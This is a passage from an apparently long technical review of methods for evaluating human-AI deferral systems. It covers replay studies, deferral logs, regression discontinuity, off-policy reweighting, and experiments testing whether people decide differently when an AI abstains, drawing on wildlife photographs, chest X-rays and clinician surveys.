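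This problem affects some replay data sets less than others. The laboratory tests in Dhaka did not depend on a radiologist's decision to investigate. The British mammograms had 39 months of follow-up, long enough to include the next three-yearly screening visit, so a cancer that readers missed could still enter the record. But some cancers found at that visit would not have been visible on the first mammogram, and the replay counts those as misses for everyone.

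### Steps that never took place

A proposed workflow may include a step that nobody has carried out. Suppose a hospital wants a second physician to arbitrate whenever the first physician and the AI disagree. The hospital's old records contain no such arbitration, because physicians were working without an AI. An evaluator can run a new AI on old X-rays but, as D'Amour points out, cannot run a human decision process on past cases in the same way.

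The Michigan study of ARDS faced this problem in its audit strategy, and used the rating that a second, randomly chosen physician had already given the X-ray. The published averages allow a rough estimate of how much the audit's accuracy depends on that choice. The audit needed 123 readings per 100 X-rays, so the physician and the AI must have disagreed on about 23% of them. Because the decision was yes-or-no, exactly one of them was right in each disagreement. Physicians were 80.8% accurate and the AI was 84.7% accurate, so both were right on about 71% of X-rays, and the AI was right in about 58% of the disagreements. The audit's accuracy would then vary with the arbitrator as follows.

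| How the arbitrator decides | Accuracy of the audit |
|---|---|
| Always sides with the first physician | 80.8% |
| Always sides with the AI | 84.7% |
| As the second physician had rated the X-ray | 87.1% |
| Always correctly | about 94% |

The 87.1% figure implies that the second physician was right in about 69% of disagreements. But that physician had rated the X-ray without knowing about the disagreement. An arbitrator who sees both opinions may lean towards one of them, and if the arbitrator usually sided with the AI, the result would be close to 84.7%. The 87.1% figure is probably also a little too high because the second physician's own vote counted towards most versions of the majority label.

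Breast screening programmes with two readers record arbitration only for disagreements between two people. Suppose an AI replaces the second reader and disagrees with the first. If the two human readers had also disagreed about that mammogram, the evaluator can use the recorded arbitration, assuming that the arbitrator would have decided the same way with an AI on one side. If the two readers had agreed, no arbitration took place. Keeping their shared answer assumes that an arbitrator would always overrule the AI, so the evaluation could never credit the AI with finding a cancer that both readers missed. Assuming that the arbitrator is always right gives an upper limit on the team's performance, but the evaluator may not be able to calculate it, because a woman whom both readers sent home may never have had the biopsy that would show whether she had cancer.

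These cases are few enough that an evaluator could ask new arbitrators to read them, which would turn part of the replay into a reader study.

### Logs from a system already in use

The records of a running deferral system have a different gap. People decide only the deferred cases, so there are no new human decisions on the cases the AI keeps. Palomba and colleagues work out what evaluators can still learn from these records, both when they include the AI's predictions for the deferred cases and when they don't.

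#### When the AI's predictions exist for every case

In their scenario 1, the evaluator has AI predictions for all cases and human decisions for the deferred ones. For example, an online platform might use an AI to moderate most posts for hate speech and pass a few to people. The platform can also run its model on the deferred posts, which takes almost no compute.

For each deferred post, the effect of deferring is 1 if the person was right and the AI wrong, −1 if the AI was right and the person wrong, and 0 if both were right or both wrong. The average of these values is human accuracy minus AI accuracy on the deferred cases, which is the term in brackets in the replay formula. Suppose the platform deferred 500 of 10,000 posts, and moderators were right about 400 of them while the AI would have been right about 325. Deferring raised accuracy by 15 points on those posts and by 0.75 points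 across all posts. Palomba and colleagues argue that evaluators should report the gain on deferred posts, because comparing the team's overall accuracy with the AI's mixes the benefit of deferring with how often the system defers. But anyone who knows the deferred share can convert one number into the other, so it is easy to report both.

The average effect measures different things depending on where the human decisions come from. In the log of a running system that hides its output on deferred cases, moderators knew they were part of a team, so the human term is the accuracy of h(abstain). If evaluators collected the human labels separately, it is the accuracy of h(none). Evaluators can therefore use a log to measure how people perform on cases that the AI actually deferred to them, which has to be assumed in a replay. However, Palomba and colleagues tested their method on decisions from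 a simulation or from people who had labelled images or text for other purposes, not on logs, so their results describe h(none).

They applied seven deferral methods to four real data sets and one synthetic one. The table shows results for the most accurate method on each real data set. The last column is the effect multiplied by the deferred share.

| Task | Share deferred | Effect on deferred cases | Implied gain over the AI alone |
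|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting photographs into ten categories | 10% | 26.5 points | 2.7 points |
| Detecting hate speech or offensive language | 10% | 29.5 points | 3.0 points |
| Finding opacities on chest X-rays | 20% | 20.9 points | 4.2 points |
| Classifying the shapes of galaxies | 10% | 9.6 points | 1.0 point |

The effect for galaxies was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Deferring more than 30% of the galaxy images made the results worse, because the AI was better at this task than people were. For photographs and text, people and the AI were almost equally accurate overall, so deferring every case would have raised accuracy by only about 2 points. But a good rule selected a tenth of the cases, and people did much better than the AI on those.

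Scenario 1 also allows separate estimates for different groups. On the chest X-rays, deferring raised accuracy by up to 26.2 points for male patients, while the effects for female patients were smaller and not distinguishable from zero. An effect that is significant in one group and not in another doesn't establish that the two groups differ, so Palomba and colleagues go further than the evidence when they conclude that deferral benefits men but not women. They tested on a fifth of the roughly 4,400 X-rays, and only about 180 of the test X-rays were deferred in this comparison.

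A log contains both the system's answer and the person's for every deferred case, so evaluators can use it to estimate what would happen if the system deferred fewer cases. Unlike a replay on solo decisions, it can't directly show what would happen if the system deferred more cases or if people decided everything.

#### When the log has only one answer per case

In scenario 2, the AI's predictions are missing for the deferred cases. Running the model may be expensive or expose private data, or its owner may be unwilling to share unused predictions with an outside auditor. The same situation arises when a hospital asks what it gained by giving some of its physicians' cases to an AI, because nobody knows what the physicians would have decided.

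Palomba and colleagues use regression discontinuity, a method Thistlethwaite and Campbell introduced in 1960. Most deferral systems calculate a score for each case and defer the case to a person if the score reaches a threshold. Cases just above and just below the threshold should be nearly alike, except that people decide the ones above and the AI decides the ones below. A jump in the team's accuracy at the threshold therefore measures the effect of deferring.

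Suppose the threshold is 0.80. The AI decided 200 cases with scores between 0.78 and 0.80 and was right on 140, or 70%. People decided 200 cases with scores between 0.80 and 0.82 and were right on 156, or 78%. The estimated effect of deferring is 8 points, with a 95% margin of error of nearly 9 points, so even 400 cases close to the threshold are too few to be sure that deferring helped.

Simple averages can also make a gradual trend look like a jump. If the AI's accuracy falls by one point for every 0.01 increase in the score, its accuracy at the threshold would be about 69%, and the effect would be 9 points instead of 8. So the researchers fit a line on each side, giving more weight to cases near the threshold, and compare the two lines at the threshold.

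The method depends on a continuity assumption, which is that neither the AI's average accuracy nor people's jumps at the threshold when plotted against the score. The AI's accuracy is unlikely to jump, but Palomba and colleagues warn that people's might if they put extra effort into deferred cases. The measured jump would then still show what deferring achieves in practice, including the effect of the extra effort, but it would not fairly estimate how the same people perform without an AI.

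Nobody can verify the assumption directly, because only one of the two answers exists on each side. Palomba and colleagues suggest checks that can expose a violation:

- An unusual pile-up of cases on one side of the threshold suggests that someone is manipulating the scores, for example to avoid extra work.
- Features that deferral can't affect, such as a patient's age, should not differ between cases just above and just below.
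- Large jumps in accuracy at scores where nothing changes hands would cast doubt on the method.

The result applies only to cases near the threshold, but it indicates which way to move the threshold. The system should probably defer more cases if people do better than the AI there, and fewer if they do worse. At the threshold that maximizes accuracy, the difference should be close to zero. The synthetic data followed this pattern. With 80% of cases deferred, people did 35.6 points worse than the AI at the threshold, and with 40% deferred they did 48.5 points better. The difference was not significant in between, where the team's accuracy peaked.

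On the real data sets, most of the estimates were not significant. One exception was a method for detecting hate speech, for which people were 34.8 points more accurate than the AI at a threshold that deferred 10% of cases. For galaxies, a few estimates showed a significant advantage for the AI. Under Scenario 1, deferral had shown clear benefits in three of these four data sets, so an evaluation without the AI's predictions on deferred cases can miss such benefits. An organisation that plans to evaluate its system later should save those predictions from the start.

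If different offices or moderators use different thresholds, evaluators can sometimes estimate the effect for scores between those thresholds. They need new decisions to learn about cases far from any threshold. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) proposes a way to choose which tasks to re-run with the human alone or the AI alone when the budget is limited.

### Reweighting past choices

The methods so far treat each decision as a judgment that is right or wrong. But many decisions are choices between actions, such as which interest rate to offer a borrower, and the record contains only the result of the action taken. Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a different policy for choosing actions would have done, by giving more weight to past cases in which people chose what that policy would choose.

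Suppose loan officers offered a high rate to 80 of 100 similar applicants and a low rate to the other 20, and 15 of the 20 low-rate loans made a profit. The lender is considering an AI that would offer all such applicants the low rate. Each recorded case gets the weight

weight = probability that the AI makes the recorded choice ÷ probability that people made it.

For a low-rate loan this is 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5, and for a high-rate loan it is zero. The estimate is 15 × 5, or 75 profitable loans out of 100. Because 20 loans represent 100, a different outcome for one loan would change the estimate by five points. If officers had offered the low rate to only 2 applicants, each of those loans would count as 50.

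*Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) extends this method to teams. When the system sends a case to a person, the estimate uses the recorded result minus the cost of the person's time. When the AI decides, the estimate uses the reweighted result. The human part of the estimate again comes from decisions people made without an AI.

The weights correct only for recorded differences. Suppose officers gave the low rate only to applicants who impressed them in an interview, but didn't record this. If only half of the loans to the other 80 applicants would have been profitable at the low rate, the true result would be 15 + 40 = 55 profitable loans, not 75. Gao and colleagues therefore assume that, among cases with the same recorded features, people's choices are unrelated to what the results would have been. They consider this reasonable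 where decision-makers relied only on recorded information.

The method also fails if people never made the choice that the AI would make. Gao and colleagues give the example of an airline employee who never offers twice the fare to a passenger with a minor delay. The records can't show how well that offer would have worked, and the standard estimate effectively counts its result as zero. If an AI would choose an untried action for 30% of customers, and that action would succeed half the time, the estimate of the AI's success rate is 15 percentage points too low.

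A fixed deferral threshold creates the same problem in the log of a running system, because people never decide the cases the AI keeps. Palomba and colleagues therefore compare cases at the threshold instead of reweighting them. Existing methods for evaluating an AI that abstains require it to abstain partly at random, which the researchers consider impractical or unethical for a system that defers to people.

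When experts always make the same choice, Gao and colleagues suggest assuming that the alternative would have had the worse of two possible results. This is like counting every untested patient as healthy because physicians agreed that no test was necessary. Experts may have good reason to agree, as when moderators remove every post of a certain kind. If they are right, the assumption removes the bias from untried choices. If they are sometimes wrong, the resulting error is no larger than the loss from their mistakes. But under this assumption, an AI that disagrees with such experts can never look better than they do, even if they are all making the same mistake.

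Gao and colleagues tested their system on passages from biomedical papers that five online workers had labelled. They knew the correct label for every passage but told the system only whether the worker's choice was right, as in a real log. Judging by the reported totals, there were about 300 test passages, and people were right on 83% of them and the AI on 77%. When the score ignored human time, the team did exactly as well as people alone. When the score gave one point for each correct answer and deducted a tenth of a point for each human decision, the team scored 239.7, compared with 231.2 for the AI and 220.3 for people. The team's advantage on this task therefore came from saving human effort, and its size depends on how much an organisation values that effort.

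## The assumption that people treat an abstention as if there were no AI

Even with a true label and a human decision for every case, a replay uses solo decisions, h(none), in place of the decisions people make when the AI abstains, h(abstain). The unchanged-behaviour assumption bridges the two:

h(abstain) = h(none) for every deferred case.

The assumption is best understood to mean that, for each deferred case, the person is as likely to give a particular answer when the AI abstains as when there is no AI. Requiring the same answer both times would be too strict, because a physician who reads the same X-ray twice without an AI may give two different answers.

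### A weaker version, and what it leaves out

A replay that reports only accuracy can get by with less. The human term in the replay formula is an average, so it is enough that

average accuracy of h(abstain) = average accuracy of h(none), both over the deferred cases.

People may then change some of their answers, as long as the number they get right stays the same. Suppose a rule defers 100 X-rays, 50 of which show ARDS.

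| | Physicians working alone | Physicians when the AI abstains |
|---|---|---|
| ARDS found, out of 50 | 35 | 30 |
| No ARDS, correctly cleared, out of 50 | 35 | 40 |
| Right answers, out of 100 | 70 | 70 |

The replay predicts accuracy correctly, but physicians miss five more X-rays with ARDS than it predicts. If the condition is rare, a small fall in the false alarm rate can offset the effect on accuracy of a much larger rise in the rate of missed cases. Suppose 100 of 1,000 deferred X-rays show ARDS and physicians miss nine more of them. Sensitivity on the deferred X-rays drops by nine points, but accuracy stays the same if physicians also raise nine fewer false alarms on the other 900, a one-point rise in specificity.

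To predict sensitivity and specificity, an evaluator therefore needs the weaker version of the assumption to hold separately for deferred cases with the condition and for those without it. Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians were right 64% of the time when the AI abstained and 66% of the time without AI, but they missed 46% of conditions when it abstained and 39% without AI. The difference in missed conditions could be due to chance.

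### Who relies on the assumption

Bondi and colleagues wrote in 2021 that most earlier work assumed that people behave the same way when an AI abstains as they do without an AI. The rest, they said, assumed that people always choose the option with the best expected result. The first assumption is easy to overlook because it is often built into the notation. Their own formula for a deferral system uses h(x) both for the answer on a deferred photograph x and for the label that a volunteer gave without an AI.

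*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a notation that doesn't build in the assumption. It writes a person's decision as h(x, A), where A is the support the person receives, such as an AI prediction or the opinions of experts. "Human alone" is one possible value of A. Records of a new person's decisions under every form of support rarely exist, so the paper's tool, Modiste, estimates the person's error rate under each form while they work. But "human alone" in Modiste describes someone who gets no support on the current question and may have had some on the previous one, which is closer to h(abstain) than to h(none).

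Besides the Michigan study of ARDS by Farzaneh and colleagues, Jabbour and colleagues cite two studies as making this assumption. To estimate the effect of hiding some of the AI's diagnoses, one study, on knee injuries, assumed that clinicians would return to the diagnoses they had made without the AI.

The other citation is less directly relevant. In *Selective Prediction With Long Short-term Memory Using Unit-Wise Batch Standardization*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022) used recordings of people's movements and heartbeats to train models that can decline to answer. They measured the models' errors on answered cases and how close the share of answered cases came to a target. Nobody classified the remaining cases, so the study contains no human decisions to replay. The paper only remarks at the end that selective prediction can maximize the combined performance of people and AI.

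The assumption is still in use. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, simulated emergency departments in which a second model, the auditor, hides predictions that are likely to be wrong or uncertain. The simulated clinicians accepted every visible warning about elderly patients and certain other groups, and 20% of visible warnings about everyone else. When the auditor hid a prediction, the simulation apparently used the clinician's recorded decision. In one triage test with an artificially accurate AI, the team scored 0.772 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the same as clinicians alone. The auditor had presumably hidden every prediction that could have changed a decision, and the simulation treated this as if the hospital had no AI.

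Brown and colleagues varied the 20% figure to see whether their results depended on it, but they did not vary how clinicians respond to a hidden prediction. They acknowledge that they did not consider how users would interpret a missing alert.

### The argument for it

Papers seldom argue for this assumption, but the argument would be roughly that a physician who receives a deferred X-ray sees the same image as a physician with no AI, learns nothing about the patient from the abstention, and does the same task with the same effort. On this view, nothing that could affect the decision has changed, so the physician would make the same decision.

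The conclusion follows if all of this is true, but each part is doubtful.

#### Whether an abstention carries information

The Serengeti photographs show that an abstention can be informative. About seven in ten are empty, because heat or wind set off the camera. The rule that Bondi and colleagues chose deferred 1,297 of about 150,000 test photographs, and 603 of those contained an animal. A volunteer who knows only that a photograph came from these cameras should put the chance of an animal at about 30%, but one who also knows that the AI deferred should put it at 603/1,297, or 46%.

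Bayes' rule gives the effect on a decision. In terms of odds, it is

odds after the evidence = odds before × (how common the evidence is with an animal ÷ how common it is without one).

The odds of an animal are 30:70, or 0.43, before the volunteer learns of the deferral, and 603:694, or 0.87, afterwards. Suppose the volunteer also notices a brown smudge that is twice as common in photographs with an animal as in empty ones. With no AI, the odds become 0.43 × 2 = 0.86, a probability of 46%, and the best answer is "empty". After a deferral, the odds become 0.87 × 2 = 1.74, a probability of 63%, and the best answer is "animal". This assumes that the smudge is as good a clue in deferred photographs as in others. A volunteer who gave the same answer both times would ignore useful evidence.

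An AI's deferral can give viewers useful information even though the AI decides whether to defer by looking at the same photograph they see. People overlook distant or camouflaged animals, and the AI's difficulty with a photograph can be a hint that there is something to find. The deferral would add nothing for a viewer who extracted everything the image contains.

The hospital cases used by Jabbour and colleagues have a similar pattern. Always giving the more common answer would have been right for 68% of all the conditions, but for only 53.5% of those where the AI could abstain. The more common answer overall was probably that the condition was absent. If so, an abstention raised the chance that the patient had the condition from about 32% to about half.

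The researchers told clinicians to treat an abstention as neutral. Before continuing, clinicians had to confirm that an abstention left open whether the patient had the condition, and that they should make their own assessment. In effect, they had to agree to the unchanged-behaviour assumption. They still rated the cases as slightly harder than clinicians without AI did (1.27 compared with 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 4). If they had reasoned from the rates above, they would have diagnosed more conditions, but if anything they diagnosed fewer. So Bayes' rule can show that a rational person might change their answer, but it is a poor predictor of which way real people will change theirs.

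#### Whether the task is the same

The Michigan physicians rated X-rays from past patients for research, so no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Farzaneh and colleagues suggest that a hospital could connect the AI to its care protocols, so that a finding of ARDS would set gentler ventilation as the default. A physician's answer on a deferred X-ray would then affect the patient's treatment, and the physician might weigh a missed case against a false alarm differently.

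They also suggest a dashboard that labels each X-ray as consistent with ARDS, inconsistent with it, or uncertain. A physician using it would see the "uncertain" label before opening the image, but the ratings in the replay came from people who had not seen that label.

#### Whether people make the same effort

Bondi and colleagues suspect that people concentrate harder when they learn that the AI deferred, because they infer that the photograph is difficult. If so, a replay would underestimate the team's performance. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that a similar reaction could do harm, because clinicians who think a case is harder after an abstention may switch from quick, intuitive judgment to slow analysis, which some research associates with more diagnostic errors. Neither study measured effort directly, so both explanations are guesses. People may also work differently because the AI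 has taken most of the easy cases.

### Announced, silent and partial abstention

How badly the assumption fails probably depends on what the person can see.

When an abstention is announced, the person knows that the AI has withheld something and can reason as in the Serengeti example. Even someone who doesn't know the rates can conclude that the case is unusual.

A silent abstention seems closer to having no AI, but people can often infer that the AI abstained. If the AI decides four-fifths of a hospital's X-rays and sends the rest to physicians, every X-ray a physician sees is one the AI deferred. The hospital could disguise this by also sending physicians some X-rays that the AI would otherwise decide, but that would reduce the saving in workload.

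The absence of an alert can also be misleading. Suppose an emergency department sees 1,000 patients, 60 of whom will deteriorate. An AI would raise alerts for 200 patients, including 45 of those who will deteriorate, but an auditor hides 60 of the alerts as unreliable. Ten of the hidden alerts are for patients who will deteriorate.

| Group | Patients | Will deteriorate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
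| Everyone | 1,000 | 60 | 6.0% |
| No alert on the screen | 860 | 25 | 2.9% |
| Alert hidden by the auditor | 60 | 10 | 16.7% |

A nurse with no AI would start by assuming that a patient has a 6% risk of deteriorating. A nurse who is used to the alerts would reasonably find a blank screen reassuring, since only 2.9% of patients without an alert deteriorate. But the screen is also blank for the 60 patients with hidden alerts, whose risk is almost 17%. This nurse would therefore worry less about these patients than a nurse with no AI would.

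Brown and colleagues also suggest that if users learn that a missing alert often means the AI was wrong, they may trust the visible alerts too much. Abstention would then change decisions on cases where the AI didn't abstain, and a replay leaves out this effect too.

In a partial abstention, the AI hides one output and shows others for the same case. Jabbour and colleagues selected 28 predictions, across 23 patients, that the AI could hide. Another 41 predictions for the same patients stayed visible. A clinician might see a high score for pneumonia beside a message that the AI defers on heart failure. Pneumonia would explain the patient's breathlessness, so the clinician may look less hard for a second cause. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that the displayed conditions may also seem more likely because they come to mind more easily. Solo decisions are an especially poor substitute here because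 the people who made them had seen no AI output for any of the conditions.

### How large the error can be

The kept cases again cancel out when one accuracy is subtracted from the other, which leaves

actual team accuracy − replay estimate = d × (accuracy when the AI abstains − solo accuracy),

where d is the deferred share and both accuracies are for the deferred cases. A negative result means that the replay was too optimistic.

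In the Michigan study, d was 0.208, so each one-point drop in physicians' performance on the deferred X-rays lowers the team's performance by about a fifth of a point.

| Change in physicians' accuracy on deferred X-rays | Team's gain over the AI alone |
|---|---|
| 5 points better | 3.2 points |
| No change, as the replay assumes | 2.1 points |
| 2 points worse | 1.7 points |
| 5 points worse | 1.1 points |
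| 10.2 points worse | none |
| 15 points worse | −1.0 point |

The break-even point of 10.2 is the physicians' lead over the AI on the deferred X-rays. That lead is uncertain, so a much smaller change in behaviour might erase the gain. Deferring fewer cases doesn't by itself protect the gain, because d multiplies both the gain and the error.

Some conclusions from the same replay depend much less on this assumption than others. The team beat physicians working alone by 6.1 points. Physicians' accuracy on the deferred X-rays would have to fall by about 29 points, to around 40%, to cancel that advantage, and 40% is worse than guessing. But the team's sensitivity was only 0.7 points higher than that of the AI alone. With 88 X-rays showing ARDS, this is less than one X-ray, so one more miss among the deferred cases would erase the improvement.

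### Using a replay only to compare rules

The best defence of replays is that they can be useful without predicting a team's accuracy exactly. Brown and colleagues argue that testing every idea in a randomized trial would be too slow and expensive, and that putting untested models into hospital systems could harm patients and damage clinicians' trust. They propose using simulation first to decide which ideas to develop further.

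This works well for rejecting rules that can't achieve enough. People can do no better than get every deferred case right, so the most that a rule can add to the accuracy of the AI alone is

d × (1 − AI accuracy on deferred cases).

The Serengeti rule deferred about 0.9% of the test photographs, and the AI was right on 57.7% of those. The gain in accuracy therefore cannot exceed about 0.4 points, however people respond to the deferral. An organisation that needed a gain of two points could reject this rule without recruiting volunteers to test it.

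Using a replay to rank rules is less reliable. If two rules defer the same share of cases, and people's accuracy on those cases changes by the same amount under both, the replay is off by the same amount for each and the ranking is correct. But suppose one rule defers 10% of cases and scores 86% in a replay, while another defers 40% and scores 87%. If people are five points less accurate on deferred cases than they would be without AI, the first team's accuracy falls to 85.5% and the second's to 85%, so the replay's ranking is wrong.

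The ranking of the Michigan strategies could also change. The deferral strategy scored only 0.9 points higher than averaging the physician's rating with the AI's. In the averaging strategy, physicians could rate every X-ray without seeing the AI's output or an abstention, so their solo ratings are a more reasonable stand-in. The deferral strategy would lose its lead if physicians did more than about 4.3 points worse on the deferred X-rays than they did alone, which is less than half the drop that would erase its gain over the AI alone.

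The same problem affects the choice of threshold. A rule fitted to solo decisions defers cases wherever people were more accurate than the AI. If people's accuracy falls by five percentage points when the AI abstains, the rule should defer only where their solo advantage was greater than five points, so the fitted rule will send them too many cases.

A replay can't rank designs that differ only in what people are told. Bondi and colleagues tested four ways of presenting a deferred photograph, with and without a notice of the deferral and with and without the AI's prediction. A replay would give all four the same score because it would use the same solo decisions for each.

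## Experiments on how people respond when the AI abstains

Researchers could test the unchanged-behaviour assumption directly by giving the same deferred cases to two groups of people, one working with an AI that abstains and the other working without AI. Three experiments come close to this, with mixed results. People judging wildlife photographs did better when they learned that the AI had deferred. Clinicians left more patients untreated. People sorting pictures of everyday objects did about equally well either way.

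### Four messages about wildlife photographs

Bondi and colleagues recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 Serengeti photographs that the AI had deferred. Participants rated how sure they were that an animal was present. Each participant saw 20 photographs with a notice that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction, 20 with both and 20 with neither. The researchers picked the photographs so that half contained an animal and the AI was right on half of them, so guessing would score 50%.

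| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No notice of deferral | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Notice of deferral | 61.9% | about 59% |

(The paper gives averages across conditions instead of the two figures on the right, which follow from those averages.)

The notice raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points when the prediction was hidden, which is less than one extra correct answer per 20 photographs. The reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.7 to 5.3 points, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance.

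Showing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8% on average. The figures suggest that people followed right and wrong predictions about equally readily, but that wrong predictions changed more answers because people disagreed with them more often to begin with. Without any message, 30.4% of judgments disagreed with the AI on photographs it had right, and 55.1% on photographs it had wrong. When people saw the prediction and no notice, their accuracy rose by 5.1 points on the first group and fell by 8.7 points on the second. In both groups, people switched to the AI's answer in about one in six of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed with it.

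The practice round may have encouraged this. The AI was right on nine of the ten examples that participants worked through with its help, but on only half of the photographs that followed. The notice seems to have corrected some of the misplaced trust. On photographs the AI got wrong, people were right 41.9% of the time when they saw only the prediction, and 50.6% of the time on average under the other three messages.

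#### What the no-message condition measures

The no-message photographs are a case of silent abstention, although Bondi and colleagues describe them as people classifying images by themselves. Participants had already read about the AI, practised with it and answered questions about its strengths and weaknesses, and the no-message photographs were mixed in with the others. The 3.5 points are therefore the difference between announced and silent abstention. The experiment did not measure h(none), so nobody can tell from it whether a replay based on solo decisions would have been too high or too low.

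Mixing photographs with and without the notice may also have exaggerated its effect. The researchers didn't tell participants that the AI had deferred all 80 photographs. A participant who had just read "AI model deferred" above one photograph could reasonably assume that the next one, with no message, was easier and look at it less carefully. In real use, volunteers would see only deferred photographs, so there would be no such contrast, and they might soon stop paying attention to a notice that never changed.

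Two experts who work with the Serengeti photographs also took the survey, and both did better with the notice. That is mildly encouraging, though Bondi and colleagues don't expect the pattern to hold across data sets, levels of expertise or ways of using an AI.

### What a 1% deferral rate excuses

The deferral rule in this system sends only about 1% of photographs to people, so a 3.5-point change in accuracy on deferred photographs changes the team's overall accuracy by about 0.035 points (0.01 × 3.5). The rule deferred 1,297 test photographs, and a 3.5-point increase in accuracy on those is about 45 more correct answers.

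Someone who only wants to forecast this system's overall accuracy can therefore ignore how people respond to deferral. Such a forecast may be all a conservation project needs, because the system's main appeal is that it saves time. The researchers estimate that people would spend at most three hours a month on deferred photographs, compared with about 302 hours reviewing every photograph.

The low deferral rate limits how much an error in the assumption about behaviour affects the team's accuracy, but it doesn't make the assumption more accurate. At the Michigan hospital's deferral rate of 20.8%, the same 3.5-point change would move the team's accuracy by 0.7 points, a third of the 2.1-point gain estimated in the replay.

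A low deferral rate also doesn't help someone decide whether human review is worth paying for. On the photographs in the experiment, people beat the AI by 8.4 points without the notice and 11.9 points with it, so the notice raised the benefit of asking a person by about 40%. This increase is the same whether the system defers 1% of photographs or 50%, because the benefit and the change in it are both proportional to the deferral rate.

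Overall accuracy may also be the wrong measure. A project counting a rare animal that appears mostly in dark or distant shots could depend heavily on that 1%.

### Clinicians whose AI hid some of its predictions

Jabbour and colleagues studied 259 clinicians in nine US states. They wrote 45 cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked the clinicians whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease, and what treatment they would give. A patient could have any combination of the three or none. An AI model made a prediction for each condition in each case, 135 in total.

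Each clinician worked through nine cases in an online survey, the first three without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and 134 to use a version that hid some. That version could hide 28 predictions, which the researchers picked because the model was right on only 10% of them on average. The model was right 91% of the time on the remaining 107.

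No real abstention rule could find an AI's mistakes this reliably. The researchers chose the predictions by hand so that a poor rule wouldn't obscure how clinicians respond to a hidden prediction. The table shows how clinicians did on the 28 conditions involved.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: accuracy | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Diagnosis: false negatives | 39% | 44% | 46% |
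| Diagnosis: false positives | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Treatment: accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment: false negatives | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Treatment: false positives | 40% | 55% | 41% |

(The figures for diagnostic accuracy come from the paper's summary. A table in its appendix has 63%, 53% and 62%, with the same pattern.)

#### Which differences are solid

The clearest result is that showing wrong predictions lowered the accuracy of both diagnosis and treatment by at least ten points compared with no AI. Both drops were statistically significant. Hiding the predictions recovered most of the loss in diagnosis but less than half of the loss in treatment. The remaining gaps relative to no AI, 2 points for diagnosis and 7 for treatment, were not significant.

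The paper's summary reports an 18% increase in missed diagnoses and a 35% increase in missed treatments when the AI abstained. Both are relative increases. Missed diagnoses rose 7 percentage points, from 39% to 46%. Among patients who needed a treatment, the share who would go without it rose 11 points, from 31% to 42%.

The rise in missed treatments was significant (p < 0.05), but the rise in missed diagnoses was not. The treatment result is still far from certain, because it is one of several comparisons and rests on 28 predictions about 23 patients. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 22% to 42% with no AI and 31% to 53% when the AI abstained.

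False alarms in diagnosis fell by the same 7 points, which nearly cancelled the effect of the missed diagnoses on accuracy. Unnecessary treatments stayed at about 40%, so nothing offset the extra missed treatments. A replay judged only on diagnostic accuracy would have passed this test even though it was wrong about how many patients got the treatment they needed.

#### Whether the hospital would still be better off

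Nearly all of the 107 predictions that stayed visible were correct, and they raised treatment accuracy on those cases from 76% with no AI to 81% among clinicians who saw every prediction and 83% among those whose AI sometimes abstained. If all 135 predictions are weighted equally, overall treatment accuracy is about 73% with no AI, 75% with all predictions shown and 77% with the other 28 hidden.

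So abstention was the best of the three arrangements in this experiment, even though clinicians did worse on the conditions whose predictions were hidden than they had with no AI. A replay that used clinicians' solo decisions for those 28 would have predicted nearly 79%, about 1.5 points too high. A hospital using a realistic abstention rule should expect less than 77%, because the rule would show some wrong predictions and hide some good ones.

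#### Problems with the comparison

Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first. They may have been tired or more practised by the time they reached the cases with AI, so the comparison between no AI and abstention can't separate these effects from the effect of the AI. The comparison between shown and hidden predictions doesn't have this problem, because the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to those two groups, and both groups used the AI in the last six cases.

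The fixed order of the cases matters most for the main finding. Missed treatments rose by about the same amount in both groups, from 31% to 41% with the prediction shown and to 42% with it hidden. Clinicians prescribing less towards the end of the survey would produce the same pattern. In the group that saw the predictions, a wrong "no" from the AI could also have led clinicians to withhold a treatment. And if clinicians had been prescribing less across the board, unnecessary treatments should also have fallen, but they didn't. Still, the study would have been better with a third group that worked through all nine cases without AI, or with the cases in varied order.

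Because the abstentions were partial, the experiment doesn't directly show what would happen in a hospital where the AI either reads an X-ray or passes the whole image to a physician.

Jabbour and colleagues also acknowledge that an online survey lacks the pressure of a real ward. The median clinician finished all nine cases in about 20 minutes, and no patient's health depended on the answers. People might rely on the AI more or less when a mistake has consequences. The researchers suggest that formal training in what an abstention means might reduce missed treatments.

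### Images chosen because people are good at them

Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, come closest to testing the assumption on identical cases. They asked 196 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories such as airplane, bear and boat. Their AI had learned from past human answers which images people tend to get right, and deferred an image when it estimated that a person was more likely to be right than it was. (The researchers call this delegation.)

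Each participant sorted 20 images under one of three conditions:

- In the announced condition, the researchers explained that the AI would decide for each image whether to label it or pass it on. Participants sorted deferred images, and also saw five images that the AI had already labelled.
- In the hidden condition, participants sorted images from the same deferred set, but the instructions said nothing about an AI.
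- In the human-alone condition, participants had the same instructions as in the hidden condition, but their images were a random selection from the whole test set.

Average accuracy was 84.5% in the announced condition, 83.7% in the hidden condition and 67.1% in the human-alone condition. The AI would have been right on 60% of the deferred images.

#### The comparison that tests the assumption

The human-alone group saw different images, so it is a poor baseline. The AI had deferred images that suited people, and anyone would be expected to do better on them. The hidden group and the human-alone group had the same instructions, so the gap of almost 17 points between them must come from the images, including any confidence people gained from an easier set.

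The hidden group is the better baseline for a replay. Its participants did not know that an AI had helped choose the deferred images they saw, so their answers are very close to h(none) on deferred cases. The announced group's answers are h(abstain). The two groups differed by 0.8 points, which could easily be due to chance.

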